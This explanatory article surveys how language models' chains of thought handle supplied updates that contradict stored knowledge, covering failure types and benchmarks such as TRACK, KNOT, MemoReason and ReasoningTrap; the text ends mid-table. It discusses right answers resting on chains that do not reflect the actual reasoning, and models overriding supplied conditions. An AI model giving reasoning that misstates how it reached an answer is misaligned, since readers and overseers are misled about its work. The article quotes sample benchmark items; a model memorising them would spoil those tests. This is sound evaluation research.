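# When a language model's chain of thought uses new information but keeps an outdated line of reasoning

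## What an outdated line of reasoning is, and how it differs from ignoring the context

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. What it learns about the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This stored knowledge (papers often write "parametric knowledge") goes out of date. For example, a model may still name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, or write Python code with a function that the library has since dropped (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*). Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every such change, so developers usually put the newer information in the model's input, as a document, a correction or a search result. This information is called supplied context, and using it to update what a model says without changing the weights is called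 in-context editing.

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the context given to a model and the model's stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include contradictions between two pieces of context and contradictions within the stored knowledge itself. Contradictions within stored knowledge show up when a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question.

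*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways context can relate to what a model has stored, using the stored fact that the earth is spherical as an example. Context can support this fact by repeating it, conflict with it ("the earth is flat"), be irrelevant to it ("the earth orbits around the sun"), or complement it. In the last case, the context "Z-man was born on earth" combines with the stored fact to give the shape of Z-man's home planet. An update to a single fact often involves two of these relations at once. The model has to drop one stored fact and keep using the others that the update doesn't change, which is harder than simply trusting the context.

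Many models now write out intermediate steps before or with their answer. These steps are called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain before it answers. A reader can use the chain to see what a model did with an update, or at least what it wrote about it.

### Facts, chains and structure

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), such as (John Farrell, employer, Boston Red Sox). An update replaces the object, and *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) writes it as (s, r, o → o*). In this notation, moving Farrell, a baseball manager, to a Dutch football club is (John Farrell, employer, Boston Red Sox → FC Groningen). This fictional update comes from *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), which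 pairs it with the question "What sport is associated with the employer of John Farrell?"

That is a multi-hop question: answering it takes several facts linked in order. *MQuAKE* (2023), the collection from which the Farrell question comes, builds its questions out of such links, with the object of each fact serving as the subject of the next. Before the update the chain of facts runs

(John Farrell, employer, Boston Red Sox), (Boston Red Sox, sport, baseball)

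and after it

(John Farrell, employer, FC Groningen), (FC Groningen, sport, association football).

Changing one object has changed everything after it in the chain, including the answer, but the relations are still [employer, sport]. That ordered list is the reasoning structure, meaning the chain's operations without the names that fill it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls it the reasoning framework and treats it as independent of the edits. Finding the sport requires looking up Farrell's employer and then that employer's sport, whoever the employer is.

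The update gives Farrell's club but not the sport the club plays. A correct chain of thought therefore takes the club from the context and then the sport from stored knowledge.

### The original claim

In an appendix (C.1) to their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a model can take in the context and still produce a chain of thought that does not logically fit it. This is a reasoning-path conflict: the chain "may still follow an outdated or incompatible reasoning structure". They make this point in arguing against contrastive and context-aware decoding, which give the supplied context more weight while the model generates text. Those methods assume that the model overlooked the context.

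This claim is an observation, and the appendix gives no count of how often it happens. The paper's scores record only whether the final answer was right, so they cannot separate cases where the model overlooked an update from cases where it took the update in and then mishandled it. The one example is also narrower than the claim. It describes chains that respond to an edited fact by "clarifying and rectifying" it. Disputing the edited fact is certainly an error, but calling the structure of such a chain outdated is a stretch. The claim covers several different failures, which it helps to distinguish.

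### Five ways for a chain to fail an update

Invented chains of thought for the Farrell question show the differences. The row on method needs an update with more facts, for reasons given below. Its context also states that FC Groningen now runs teams in several sports and that Farrell coaches its basketball team.

| Outcome | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | FC Groningen employs Farrell. FC Groningen plays association football. | Association football |
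| Update ignored | The Boston Red Sox employ Farrell. The Red Sox play baseball. | Baseball |
| Update disputed | The context gives FC Groningen as the employer, but that is a mistake. Farrell works for the Red Sox, who play baseball. | Baseball |
| Old consequence kept | FC Groningen employs Farrell. His team plays baseball. | Baseball |
| Method no longer fits | FC Groningen employs Farrell. FC Groningen plays association football. | Association football (should be basketball) |
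| Right chain, old answer | FC Groningen employs Farrell. FC Groningen plays association football. | Baseball |

**Ignoring the update** is the failure that the decoding remedies are meant to address. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignore context that conflicts with their memory. It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Augenstein's group found that synthetic test data exaggerate models' resistance to context. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse problem on scientific questions, where models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases once any context was present. Augenstein also found that context shifted models more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly, which are the ones that need updating.

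Saying that a model "ignored" new information also describes only its text, not its internal activity. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that contain both an old and a new value of the same variable. When open-source models answered with the old value, probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) could still recover the new one, so the models had registered the update but failed to select it.

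A model can dispute an update after reasoning from it. Wang and colleagues give a clear example in their 2025 paper. The question asks for the occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the edits make Regina Ip the chairperson and a basketball player. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an editing method called PokeMQA, reached the answer "basketball player", but then lost it by adding that the chairperson is actually Mahmoud Abbas.

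The same thing happens when researchers train the new facts into the weights. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that some models answered correctly without a chain of thought but failed with one. In the chain, the model recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to what it had learned earlier. The paper attributes this to the implausibility of the edits, one of which makes Swedish the official language of Japan. Llama 3.1, which wrote shorter chains, lost less accuracy. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) calls this pattern "input distrust" and lists it as one of three recurring ways in which reasoning models depart from explicit conditions.

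Whether disputing an update is an error depends on the task. A model that doubts a claim about Swedish in Japan is doing what most users would want. Its doubt is an error only if the user wants it to accept the supplied facts. Feng and colleagues make a related point about their own benchmark, conceding that a model that excels at following supplied facts could be more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in its input. Rates of dispute from tests with absurd edits are therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat a true and unsurprising update.

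A chain **keeps an old consequence** when it states the new fact and then draws the conclusion that belonged to the old one. In the notation, the object of the first link is FC Groningen, but the second link still has the sport of the Red Sox, so the links no longer connect. *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge* (2024) gave an early description of this problem in models with edited weights, which gave outdated responses to questions that required reasoning from the edited fact. The old consequence can also come from text. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave models a stored chain whose conclusion the current evidence contradicted. A model that continued its own thinking from the stored chain repeated the stale conclusion, while a separate call that received the same chain as input followed the evidence.

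A model can accept an update and then make an error that doesn't come from the old fact. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) ask where the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy has its headquarters, after an update that makes NASA the manufacturer. An earlier system accepts NASA but puts the headquarters in Houston instead of Washington, D.C. This is a mistake about NASA, since reasoning from the old fact would have led to Volkswagen's home city. Wu and colleagues read the error as stored knowledge overriding the new fact, but the supplied facts don't include the location of NASA's headquarters. A grader who counts every error after an accepted update as an old consequence would wrongly include this one.

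A method no longer fits when an update changes the steps needed to answer the question. The original Farrell question cannot show this failure, because the steps [employer, sport] still work with a new employer. But if the club starts running teams in several sports, the chain has to go through [employer, team, sport]. A chain that still uses the two original steps gives a wrong answer from true premises.

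Calculations provide better examples. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) changed one condition of a problem so that its standard solution method no longer applied. Several models independently gave the exact wrong numbers that the researchers had calculated in advance using the old method. This is strong evidence that the models used that method, because unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce the same numbers. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* found similar behaviour in models including OpenAI's o3, on altered competition problems and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It calls this behaviour reasoning rigidity, meaning that a model interprets the conditions correctly but then overrides them to follow a familiar template. The outdated reasoning in these cases is a habitual solution method and need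 not involve an outdated fact.

A model can reason correctly throughout its chain of thought and still commit to the old answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which deals with models that search for information as they reason, distinguishes two properties that help describe this case. Information-think faithfulness means that the reasoning properly uses the evidence just retrieved. Think-answer faithfulness means that the latest stretch of reasoning entails the answer. A model that reasons correctly from the new evidence but gives the old answer has information-think faithfulness but lacks think-answer faithfulness.

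Strictly, a reasoning-path conflict occurs only when a chain of thought disputes the update, keeps a consequence of the old information, or uses a method that doesn't fit the new context. This excludes chains that ignore the update, since they never take in the context, and chains that reason correctly but give the old answer, since their steps do fit the context.

Nobody can tell these failures apart by looking only at the answers, since four of the five end in "baseball". *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), for instance, labels an outcome "follow" or "resist" based on the final answer. That is a reasonable way to count how often models follow the context, but it would label all four baseball rows "resist". A correct answer can be just as uninformative. Feng and colleagues describe models that reason from a former president and still give the correct birthplace for the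 current president's spouse, because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. Similarly, if the update had moved Farrell to another baseball club, a model that ignored it would still have correctly answered "baseball".

The Farrell question produced a more unusual error when Wang and colleagues ran it through EditCoT, their method for rewriting chains that contradict an update. The first rewrite was correct, but the search component then fetched an unrelated edit that assigned baseball to another Dutch club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, and a second rewrite made Farrell the manager of that club. The chain ended in "baseball", the answer from before the update, even though it contained no outdated fact. Wang and colleagues reported one or two such errors in 200 examples they inspected by hand.

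### A structure kept too long and a structure dropped too soon

The failures above concern how a model handles the update. Separately, a model can mishandle the structure of its reasoning, either by keeping a structure that should change, as in the altered calculations, or by abandoning one that should stay. On the Farrell question, for example, a chain might reason that FC Groningen employs Farrell and is in the Netherlands, so the answer is the Netherlands. This chain accepts the new employer but replaces [employer, sport] with [employer, country].

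The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues is mostly about abandoned reasoning structures. They compared the relations in a model's chains before and after editing. None of the four existing editing methods they tried scored above 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the list of relations was unchanged. The scale compares the wording of relations, so some of that gap may be paraphrase. The printed cases are clearer evidence. On the question about the Palestine Liberation Organization, the model's original chain went from Mahmoud Abbas through the Palestinian National Authority to the occupation of politician. The edited chain was a single sentence that named Regina Ip as chairperson and never reached an occupation. On another question, about the developer of iOS 9, the edits made Chiavari the capital of South Korea. The model reached Chiavari, the correct answer, and then generated a further question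 about whether Chiavari is the capital of South Korea.

Disputes explain part of this, since a chain that stops to check a fact has departed from its line of reasoning. Excessive trust in the context may explain another part. Cheng and colleagues gave models questions that required both a supplied fact and a stored one. On a set about invented organisms, Llama 3.1-70B answered "unknown" to 24% of the questions without any context and to 63% with the helpful context. A model given such context would get as far as FC Groningen and stop, because the context does not name the sport.

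If the structure of a multi-hop question does not depend on the edits, as the 2025 paper says, then swapping one employer for another can never make the structure outdated. The wording of the original 2024 claim therefore fits altered problems, where the steps themselves have to change, much better than it fits the fact-swapping questions used to test the 2024 method. The two faults also need different repairs, because holding the list of relations fixed would help a model that abandons its structure but would do harm on a problem that needs a new structure.

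### Faithful to the context, faithful to the process

Researchers call a chain "faithful" in two unrelated senses. Context faithfulness is agreement between the chain and the supplied context, which a careful reader can check by comparing the two texts. Causal faithfulness is agreement between the chain and the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the prompt P influence the answer A through the chain C (P → C → A), with no direct path P → A. One test is whether the chain is necessary, meaning that disturbing it changes the answer.

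A chain of thought for the Farrell question can be causally faithful without being faithful to the context, and vice versa. Suppose a model ignores the update and writes that the Red Sox employ Farrell and play baseball. A researcher changes "baseball" in the chain to "ice hockey", and the model's answer becomes ice hockey. By this test, the chain led to the answer, so it is causally faithful even though it contradicts the context.

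Suppose the context also mentions, in another sentence, that FC Groningen plays association football. The model's chain and answer are both correct. When the researcher changes the sport in the chain to basketball, the model still answers association football. The original chain agreed with the context at every step, but the answer did not depend on the chain; the model could have copied the answer from the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that this shortcut is possible in 1,852 of the 3,000 questions in one widely used version of *MQuAKE*, because one of the supplied facts already contains the final answer.

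Think-answer faithfulness, as *Beyond Correctness* defines it, also does not establish whether the chain caused the answer, because a chain can entail an answer that the model reached in another way. This matters in practice because correcting a bad chain will correct the answer if the answer depends on the chain, but otherwise may leave the old answer unchanged, even if the corrected chain reads perfectly.

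## Building a test in which the supplied facts contradict what the model knows

An answer of "baseball" shows a failure to use an update only if the tester knows what the model had learned beforehand and reads the chain of thought as well as the answer. Feng and colleagues designed the benchmark TRACK (Testing Reasoning Amid Conflicting Knowledge), published in January 2026, to meet both requirements. It has 500 questions in each of three areas. The Wikipedia questions each link two to six facts from a September 2025 version of Wikidata, an open database. The coding questions require functions from Python libraries, and the maths questions come from a collection of problems with worked solutions.

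### Finding out what a model is missing

The procedure first splits each question into the separate facts needed to answer it, which Feng and colleagues call atomic facts. Answering "Where was the spouse of the current UK Prime Minister born?" requires knowing who the Prime Minister is, whom that person married, and where the spouse was born. For a coding question, an atomic fact is the correct use of one library function, such as `pd.concat`, which replaced the older `df.append`. For a maths question, it is one step of the worked solution, such as subtracting 3p + e = 1.24 from 5p + e = 1.82 to get p = 0.29. Questions have about four atomic facts on average, or five in maths.

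Feng and colleagues then turn every fact into a short question and ask the model each question ten times. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judges which answers are right. A fact counts as known if the right answer is the most frequent of the ten, and as unknown otherwise. The unknown facts make up that model's knowledge gap, so the test differs slightly from model to model.

A fact can be unknown to a model without contradicting anything the model has stored. The probing instructions for the Wikipedia questions require the model to guess. A model that answers "Rishi Sunak" ten times has a belief that the update will contradict, while a model that names ten different people just doesn't know. Both get zero out of ten, so the fact counts as part of the gap either way. A count of right answers therefore can't show that models are "clearly aware they do not know it", as Feng and colleagues conclude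 from the many scores near zero. Checking whether one wrong answer dominates the ten could separate the two cases.

The counting rule is also lenient. It counts all right answers together, however the model words them, but counts wrong answers together only when their text is identical. The model answers the maths probes in whole sentences, which rarely match word for word, so one right answer in ten can be enough for a "known" label.

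### Supplying the facts and scoring the chain

The model then answers the full question twice, once closed-book, with only the question, and once open-book. The open-book prompt adds the facts the model was missing after the question, and instructs it to update any knowledge they contradict. It also includes one worked example, in which the chain of thought uses the fact that Keir Starmer is Prime Minister to reason about his wife. Feng and colleagues also pool the missing facts from 10, 100 or all 500 questions and give the model the whole pool, to imitate a system that receives many updates at once.

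They grade each response with three pass-or-fail scores:

- Answer Pass (AP) requires a correct final answer.
- Full Knowledge Entailment (FKE) requires the chain to entail every atomic fact of the question, including the facts the model already knew.
- Holistic Pass (HP) requires both, so HP = AP ∧ FKE.

GPT-5-mini also judges entailment for the Wikipedia and maths questions, reading the chain and labelling each fact as entailed, contradicted or neither. Only "entailed" passes, so a chain fails if it either omits a fact or contradicts it. The label depends on the chain's final position, so in one of the judge's sample cases, a chain that first names Sunak and later corrects itself to Starmer passes. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a similar but more rigid score, which required a model's list of intermediate answers to match the correct path exactly. That score works only for methods that break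 a question into sub-questions.

On the question about John Farrell's sport, a chain of thought that ignores the update, disputes it or keeps the old consequence would fail all three scores, so these failures can't be distinguished by score. A model that concludes "football" in its reasoning but answers "baseball" would have a different result, passing FKE and failing AP. TRACK also has no questions where an update makes the usual method wrong, as happens in the altered problems of ReasoningTrap, the test set in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*.

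### What the supplied facts changed

The table gives the Holistic Pass scores of Feng and colleagues, in per cent, first closed-book and then with the question's own missing facts.

| Model | Wikipedia | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.9 → 1.1 | 5.7 → 4.1 | 20.0 → 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.3 → 7.3 | 15.3 → 16.8 | 40.5 → 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
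| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 → 80.5 | 24.7 → 28.2 | 63.0 → 62.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

On Wikipedia questions, supplying the facts made a very large difference to the scores of the Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini, and almost none to those of the Llama models. On code, no model in the table gained more than 3.5 points, and each score had a margin of error of roughly 2 to 4 points. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models at the end of 2026.

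Strangely, Llama-3.2 11B gained only 0.6 points from the kind of help that raised Qwen-3 1.7B's score by 79 points. An older Llama model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, was 91% accurate in *Untangle the KNOT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) on questions that only required finding a contradicting fact in a document. Feng and colleagues attribute the low Llama scores to unfaithful use of the facts. They may be right, but a problem with how the Llama models handled the prompt format would produce the same scores.

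Feng and colleagues also report that a model can do worse with supplied facts than without them. The evidence for this is weak when the facts are simply added to the question. The largest drop in the table is 1.6 points, for Llama-3.2 1B on code, which is within the margin of error. Larger drops occurred when the facts were supplied in other ways. With MeLLo, which splits the question and looks up facts for each part, Llama-3.2 11B dropped from 34.8% to 20.3% on maths.

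Some models scored clearly lower when the facts for many questions were pooled. On Wikipedia questions, Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% with only the facts for the question being asked to 59.3% with facts for 10 questions, 46.7% with facts for 100 and 22.2% with facts for all 500. The largest pool can hold up to about 2,000 facts, and a typical question needs four of them. GPT-4.1-mini scored 70.8% both with only the question's facts and with the full pool. Qwen's fall therefore looks more like trouble finding the relevant facts in a long list than like relying on what it already knew. Feng and colleagues report only Holistic Pass for the pools, so it isn't clear whether the answers got worse or only the chains of thought.

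A simpler explanation than resistance to updates for the small gains on code and maths is that the models could already produce many of the "unknown" facts. The main results include questions for which a model had no knowledge gap. For GPT-4.1-mini, these made up 381 of the 500 coding questions, and the open-book prompt added nothing about them. An appendix gives scores for only the questions with a gap. On those, GPT-4.1-mini's closed-book chains already entailed every required fact in 72% of the maths questions and 63% of the coding questions, compared with 7% of the Wikipedia questions. In these cases, the model had failed to produce a step when asked about it alone, but wrote it correctly while solving the whole problem.

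Excluding the questions without a gap also makes the benefit of the facts look larger. Without those questions, GPT-4.1-mini's Holistic Pass on maths rises from 69.3% to 86.4%, a gain of 17 points instead of 7. Feng and colleagues say the exclusion doesn't change their conclusions. The models' ranking stays almost the same, but a 17-point gain seems too large to call limited.

### Right answers from unfaithful chains

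Subtracting Holistic Pass from Answer Pass gives the share of questions with a right answer and an unfaithful chain. Dividing that by Answer Pass gives the share of right answers that rest on such chains. These are the figures for Wikipedia questions with the missing facts supplied:

| Model | Right answer (AP) | Right and faithful (HP) | Right answers with an unfaithful chain |
|---|---|---|---|
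| Qwen-3 1.7B | 90.9% | 83.6% | 8% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 94.1% | 80.5% | 14% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 91.6% | 77.7% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 93.8% | 79.6% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.7% | 70.8% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 34.0% | 13.1% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 23.3% | 7.3% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 7.6% | 1.1% | 86% |

Feng and colleagues explain such cases mainly by coincidences like the shared birthplace of the two presidents' spouses. They can arise in at least two other ways. A model can copy the answer from a supplied fact, because the supplied facts can include the last one in a question's chain. It can also reason correctly but leave a step unwritten, which may be why GPT-4.1-mini scores worse here than the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B. In a quality check, two judge models found that about 12% of sampled items included a fact the question didn't need, and a chain of thought that sensibly skips such a fact also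 fails. The last column is therefore an upper limit on how many right answers came from outdated reasoning.

Feng and colleagues also sort the missing facts by position. The first required fact that a chain fails to entail is a "direct failure", and every later one is "error propagation". On average across models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts, depending on the area, and error propagation made up 7.6% to 32.2%. These labels can't establish the cascade that Feng and colleagues describe, in which one mistake derails the rest, because a bare correct answer would also count as one direct failure followed by several propagated errors.

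In the opposite case, the chain contains all the facts but the answer is still wrong. On code, o4-mini reached 77.0% on FKE but only 40.6% on Holistic Pass, so nearly half of its faithful programs failed. On their project page, Feng and colleagues attribute this gap to flawed reasoning after the model has taken in the facts correctly. But GPT-4.1-mini had a similar gap with no supplied facts (71.9% against 35.9%), so the failures have little to do with the update. For code, the FKE judge sees only the finished function and checks that it calls each library function validly. A program can meet this requirement and still compute the wrong result. The Holistic Pass verdicts are also less solid than they sound, because Feng and colleagues had difficulty setting up the tests and had GPT-5-mini decide whether each program would pass. On Wikipedia questions, o4-mini's gap between the two scores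 was 0.3 points.

The scores for models in thinking mode need careful interpretation. On maths with supplied facts, Qwen-3 1.7B got 57.6% of answers right without extended thinking, and 66.8% of its chains passed FKE. With extended thinking, it got 75.6% right, but only 19.3% of its chains passed. Taken literally, these scores would mean that thinking improved the model's answers while making its reasoning much worse.

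More likely, the judge didn't see the reasoning. In thinking mode, Qwen-3 writes a long draft and then a reply. The appendix describes the judge's input only as the model's "generated reasoning steps", and Feng and colleagues never state whether that includes the draft. If the judge read only the reply, a model that worked everything out in the draft and replied with a bare answer would fail FKE. The results suggest this happened. Responses that pass a sound measure of reasoning should be right more often than those that fail it, but 37% of the responses that passed FKE had the right answer, compared with 85% of those that failed.

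Qwen-3 8B passed FKE 81.7% of the time in the same mode, perhaps because it repeated its steps in the reply. The judge can't have read o4-mini's full thinking either, because OpenAI doesn't release it. But judging doesn't explain all the damage from thinking, which cut Qwen-3 1.7B's right answers on Wikipedia questions from 90.9% to 51.2%. The limit of 8,192 tokens (word pieces) per response may have cut some of its drafts short.

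### Whether a wrong answer comes from memory

A model that answers wrongly despite having the right facts in front of it may have fallen back on what it memorised, or it may have made some other mistake. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the memorised answer would have been. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, companies, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Each fictitious question therefore has a factual counterpart that requires the same reasoning.

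All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the factual version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 2% of 325 wrong answers matched. Familiar names evidently help models reason, but the models were not just repeating what they remembered.

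Longer reasoning did not remove the difference either. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes a long chain of thought, was 15.0 points more accurate than its non-thinking counterpart on the factual version and 12.6 points more accurate on the fictitious one. GPT-OSS-20B showed a gap at every reasoning effort setting from low to high.

These results don't carry over directly to updates, because the fully fictitious articles contain no conflict. Tighidet and colleagues replaced every familiar name and reworded giveaway descriptions so that the test would not turn into "contradiction handling". An article about an invented space programme is unlikely to make a model recall Apollo. In a second experiment, they replaced only some of the names and numbers, which came closer to creating a conflict. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached the whole. Mixing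 real and invented details made the task harder than using only invented ones, which suggests that memory interferes when familiar names remain. However, the low copying rates come from the fully fictitious articles.

Liu and colleagues found far more copying in KNOT, a 2024 dataset that changes facts about familiar subjects. In their example, the document has Lionel Messi playing for Inter Miami, while the model learned in training that he plays for Barcelona. KNOT has three levels of question. Extraction questions ask for the changed fact. Explicit reasoning questions state the steps, such as asking for the league of the club that Messi plays for. Implicit reasoning questions require the model to work out the steps, such as inferring the city where Messi lives from his club. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 94.9% on extraction, 58.5% on explicit reasoning and 38.2% on implicit reasoning.

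On the implicit questions, 28.2% of the 70B chat model's answers followed from the old fact. If no response matched both the old and new answers, these were about 46% of its errors, compared with at most 3.2% in MemoReason. The share of answers that followed from the old fact rose with model size on implicit questions, from 18.2% for the 7B chat model to 23.3% for the 13B and 28.2% for the 70B, but fell slightly on explicit questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more stored answers to fall back on when the question doesn't spell out the reasoning path.

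The models tested in KNOT are about three years older, which may explain part of the contrast. Some of the "memorised" answers in KNOT are also defensible. For example, a document about a footballer's transfer doesn't prove that he has moved house, even though footballers usually live near their clubs.

TRACK records no such comparison, although its probes collect most of the data needed for one. If the ten closed-book answers to a fact agree on "Rishi Sunak", one can look up in advance where Sunak's spouse was born and count how often a wrong answer names that place. Without this count, a low score on TRACK doesn't show whether an old belief caused the model's failure.

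### Invented updates and real ones

A test can use invented updates or real ones. *MQuAKE*, the main source of multi-hop test questions since 2023, has both kinds. One part has 9,171 questions with counterfactual edits, and the other has 1,868 based on real changes, according to *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Most later work used a sample of 3,000 questions from the counterfactual part.

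Inventing facts makes it easy to produce thousands of edits that contradict what models know. But many of the edits are absurd, and they can contradict each other. In the sample of 3,000, one edit makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, while two others say it is Fiat.

Clashes between one question's edit and another question's answer key are less visible and do more harm. One edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States, while the answer key for another question still relies on his original citizenship. A model that has both questions' facts and applies the edit correctly is marked wrong on the second question. *DeepEdit* (2024) and Zhong and colleagues both counted 998 questions out of 3,000 with this kind of fault when all edits are in the pool. The number falls to 14 when the pool holds the edits of only 100 questions, and to zero when each question is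 tested with only its own edits. The often-quoted figure of 76% for the real-update part applies only when a tester makes 100 edits and also asks the unedited questions, which the original evaluation did not do.

In another 672 of the 3,000 cases, every wording of the question leaves out a link in the chain. One is supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions ask about Mohler's own religion. After an update to his employer, a model that answers the question as written would appear to have ignored the update. Both faults can make a model appear to be relying on old information, or mishandling new information, when it isn't. Zhong and colleagues published a corrected version of the dataset.

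Real updates largely avoid this problem because facts that were all true in September 2025 don't contradict each other, so TRACK's pools of 500 questions are cleaner than MQuAKE's. But a model trained in 2026 may already have learned most of these updates. Feng and colleagues therefore probe each model separately and make it possible to regenerate the questions from newer data. Researchers also can't choose real updates so that the old and new facts lead to different answers, which explains some of the coincidental right answers in TRACK.

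KNOT, by Liu and colleagues, takes a middle course, with supplied facts that are false but not ridiculous. It starts from prominent people and places and replaces one connected name with the most similar one an automatic method could find. Controlled edits like these are useful for studying how a stored belief interferes with reasoning, as long as the tester records both possible answers. Estimating how often the failure happens in practice requires real updates.

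### When a model is right to resist

One objection to tests of this kind is that they reward gullibility, because a model that doubts a false update scores lower. This objection applies fully to KNOT and the counterfactual part of MQuAKE.

TRACK is less open to this objection because its facts are true and the prompt asks the model to adopt them, so a model that refuses is wrong and also fails to follow instructions. Feng and colleagues concede that future tests should include false and malicious input, but they argue more generally that using trustworthy information reliably is "a prerequisite for the more advanced challenge of discerning when to trust".

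The first part of this reply is right, but it doesn't show that a high score reflects good judgement. A model can't check a fact that postdates its training, so a model that believes everything could do as well on TRACK as one that weighs its sources. The prerequisite argument is weaker because, although a model gains little from recognising a true fact it can't use, training it to accept whatever it receives could make it worse at telling true from false.

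There is evidence that models struggle with the second task. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models two sources for each question, a text passage and a set of triples from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). When both sources were correct, GPT-5.1's answers exactly matched the correct ones in 87% of cases. This fell to 32% with false triples and 52% with a false passage, even though the input still contained the right answer. Models asked for a direct answer tended to follow the triples, while asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift them towards the text.

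To meet the objection, a test would ask each question twice, once with a true update and once with a false one in the same style. It would also have to give the model some basis for judging the updates, such as a dated official source for the true one and an anonymous claim for the false one. The score would count both the true updates the model used in its reasoning and the false ones it rejected.

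## Testing whether the method changes when it should and stays when it should

The tests described so far check whether particular facts appear in a chain of thought or an answer, but a chain can contain all the right facts and still combine them incorrectly. Testing the reasoning structure requires some problems that look familiar but need a new method, and some that contain new facts but still need the old one. The second kind matters because a model that changes its method after every update is no more useful than one that never does.

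### Familiar problems with one condition changed

ReasoningTrap, the test set published with *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* in May 2025, contains 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles that resemble well-known ones but have different solutions. The maths problems were adapted from 90 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 130 of the hardest questions in the MATH500 benchmark. GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each question. Then o4-mini solved the altered versions and rejected any that were inconsistent, unsolvable or too similar to the original, and a human with mathematical training checked the rest. Only 34 of the 450 AIME versions and 50 of the 650 MATH500 versions passed both checks.

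To make the puzzles, the researchers changed classic problems so that the answer became trivial. In one, the solver must measure exactly 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. In another, the solver must say which of twelve coins is heavier, after being told that all of them are identical.

The rabbit puzzle shows the failure most clearly. In the original, a pair of rabbits and its mature offspring breed every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model without extended thinking answered correctly. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be "temporarily infertile" and went back to Fibonacci growth. A grader who only checked whether the chain of thought mentions the condition would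 have passed this chain.

### Noticing a condition and using it

A model that fails such a problem may have missed the changed condition, or it may have noticed the condition and used the old method anyway. To separate these cases, the researchers sampled 16 chains for each problem and had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each chain to judge whether the model had grasped the condition. Their score, p-pass@1, counts only the chains that passed this check:

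p-pass@1 = correct answers among chains that grasped the condition ÷ all chains that grasped the condition

If 8 of the 16 chains interpret the condition correctly and 4 of those reach the right answer, p-pass@1 is 4/8 = 0.50. If no other chain reaches the right answer, ordinary accuracy is 4/16 = 0.25.

The table gives percentages for models without and with long reasoning. One row compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that the researchers paired with it. The other four rows each compare a single model with thinking off and on.

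| Models | Problems | Noticed the condition | Solved, of those noticed | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | AIME | 75.6 → 81.8 | 59.1 → 49.2 | 45.8 → 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | Puzzles | 73.0 → 97.7 | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 90.8 → 76.8 | 45.1 → 33.3 | 43.4 → 29.6 |
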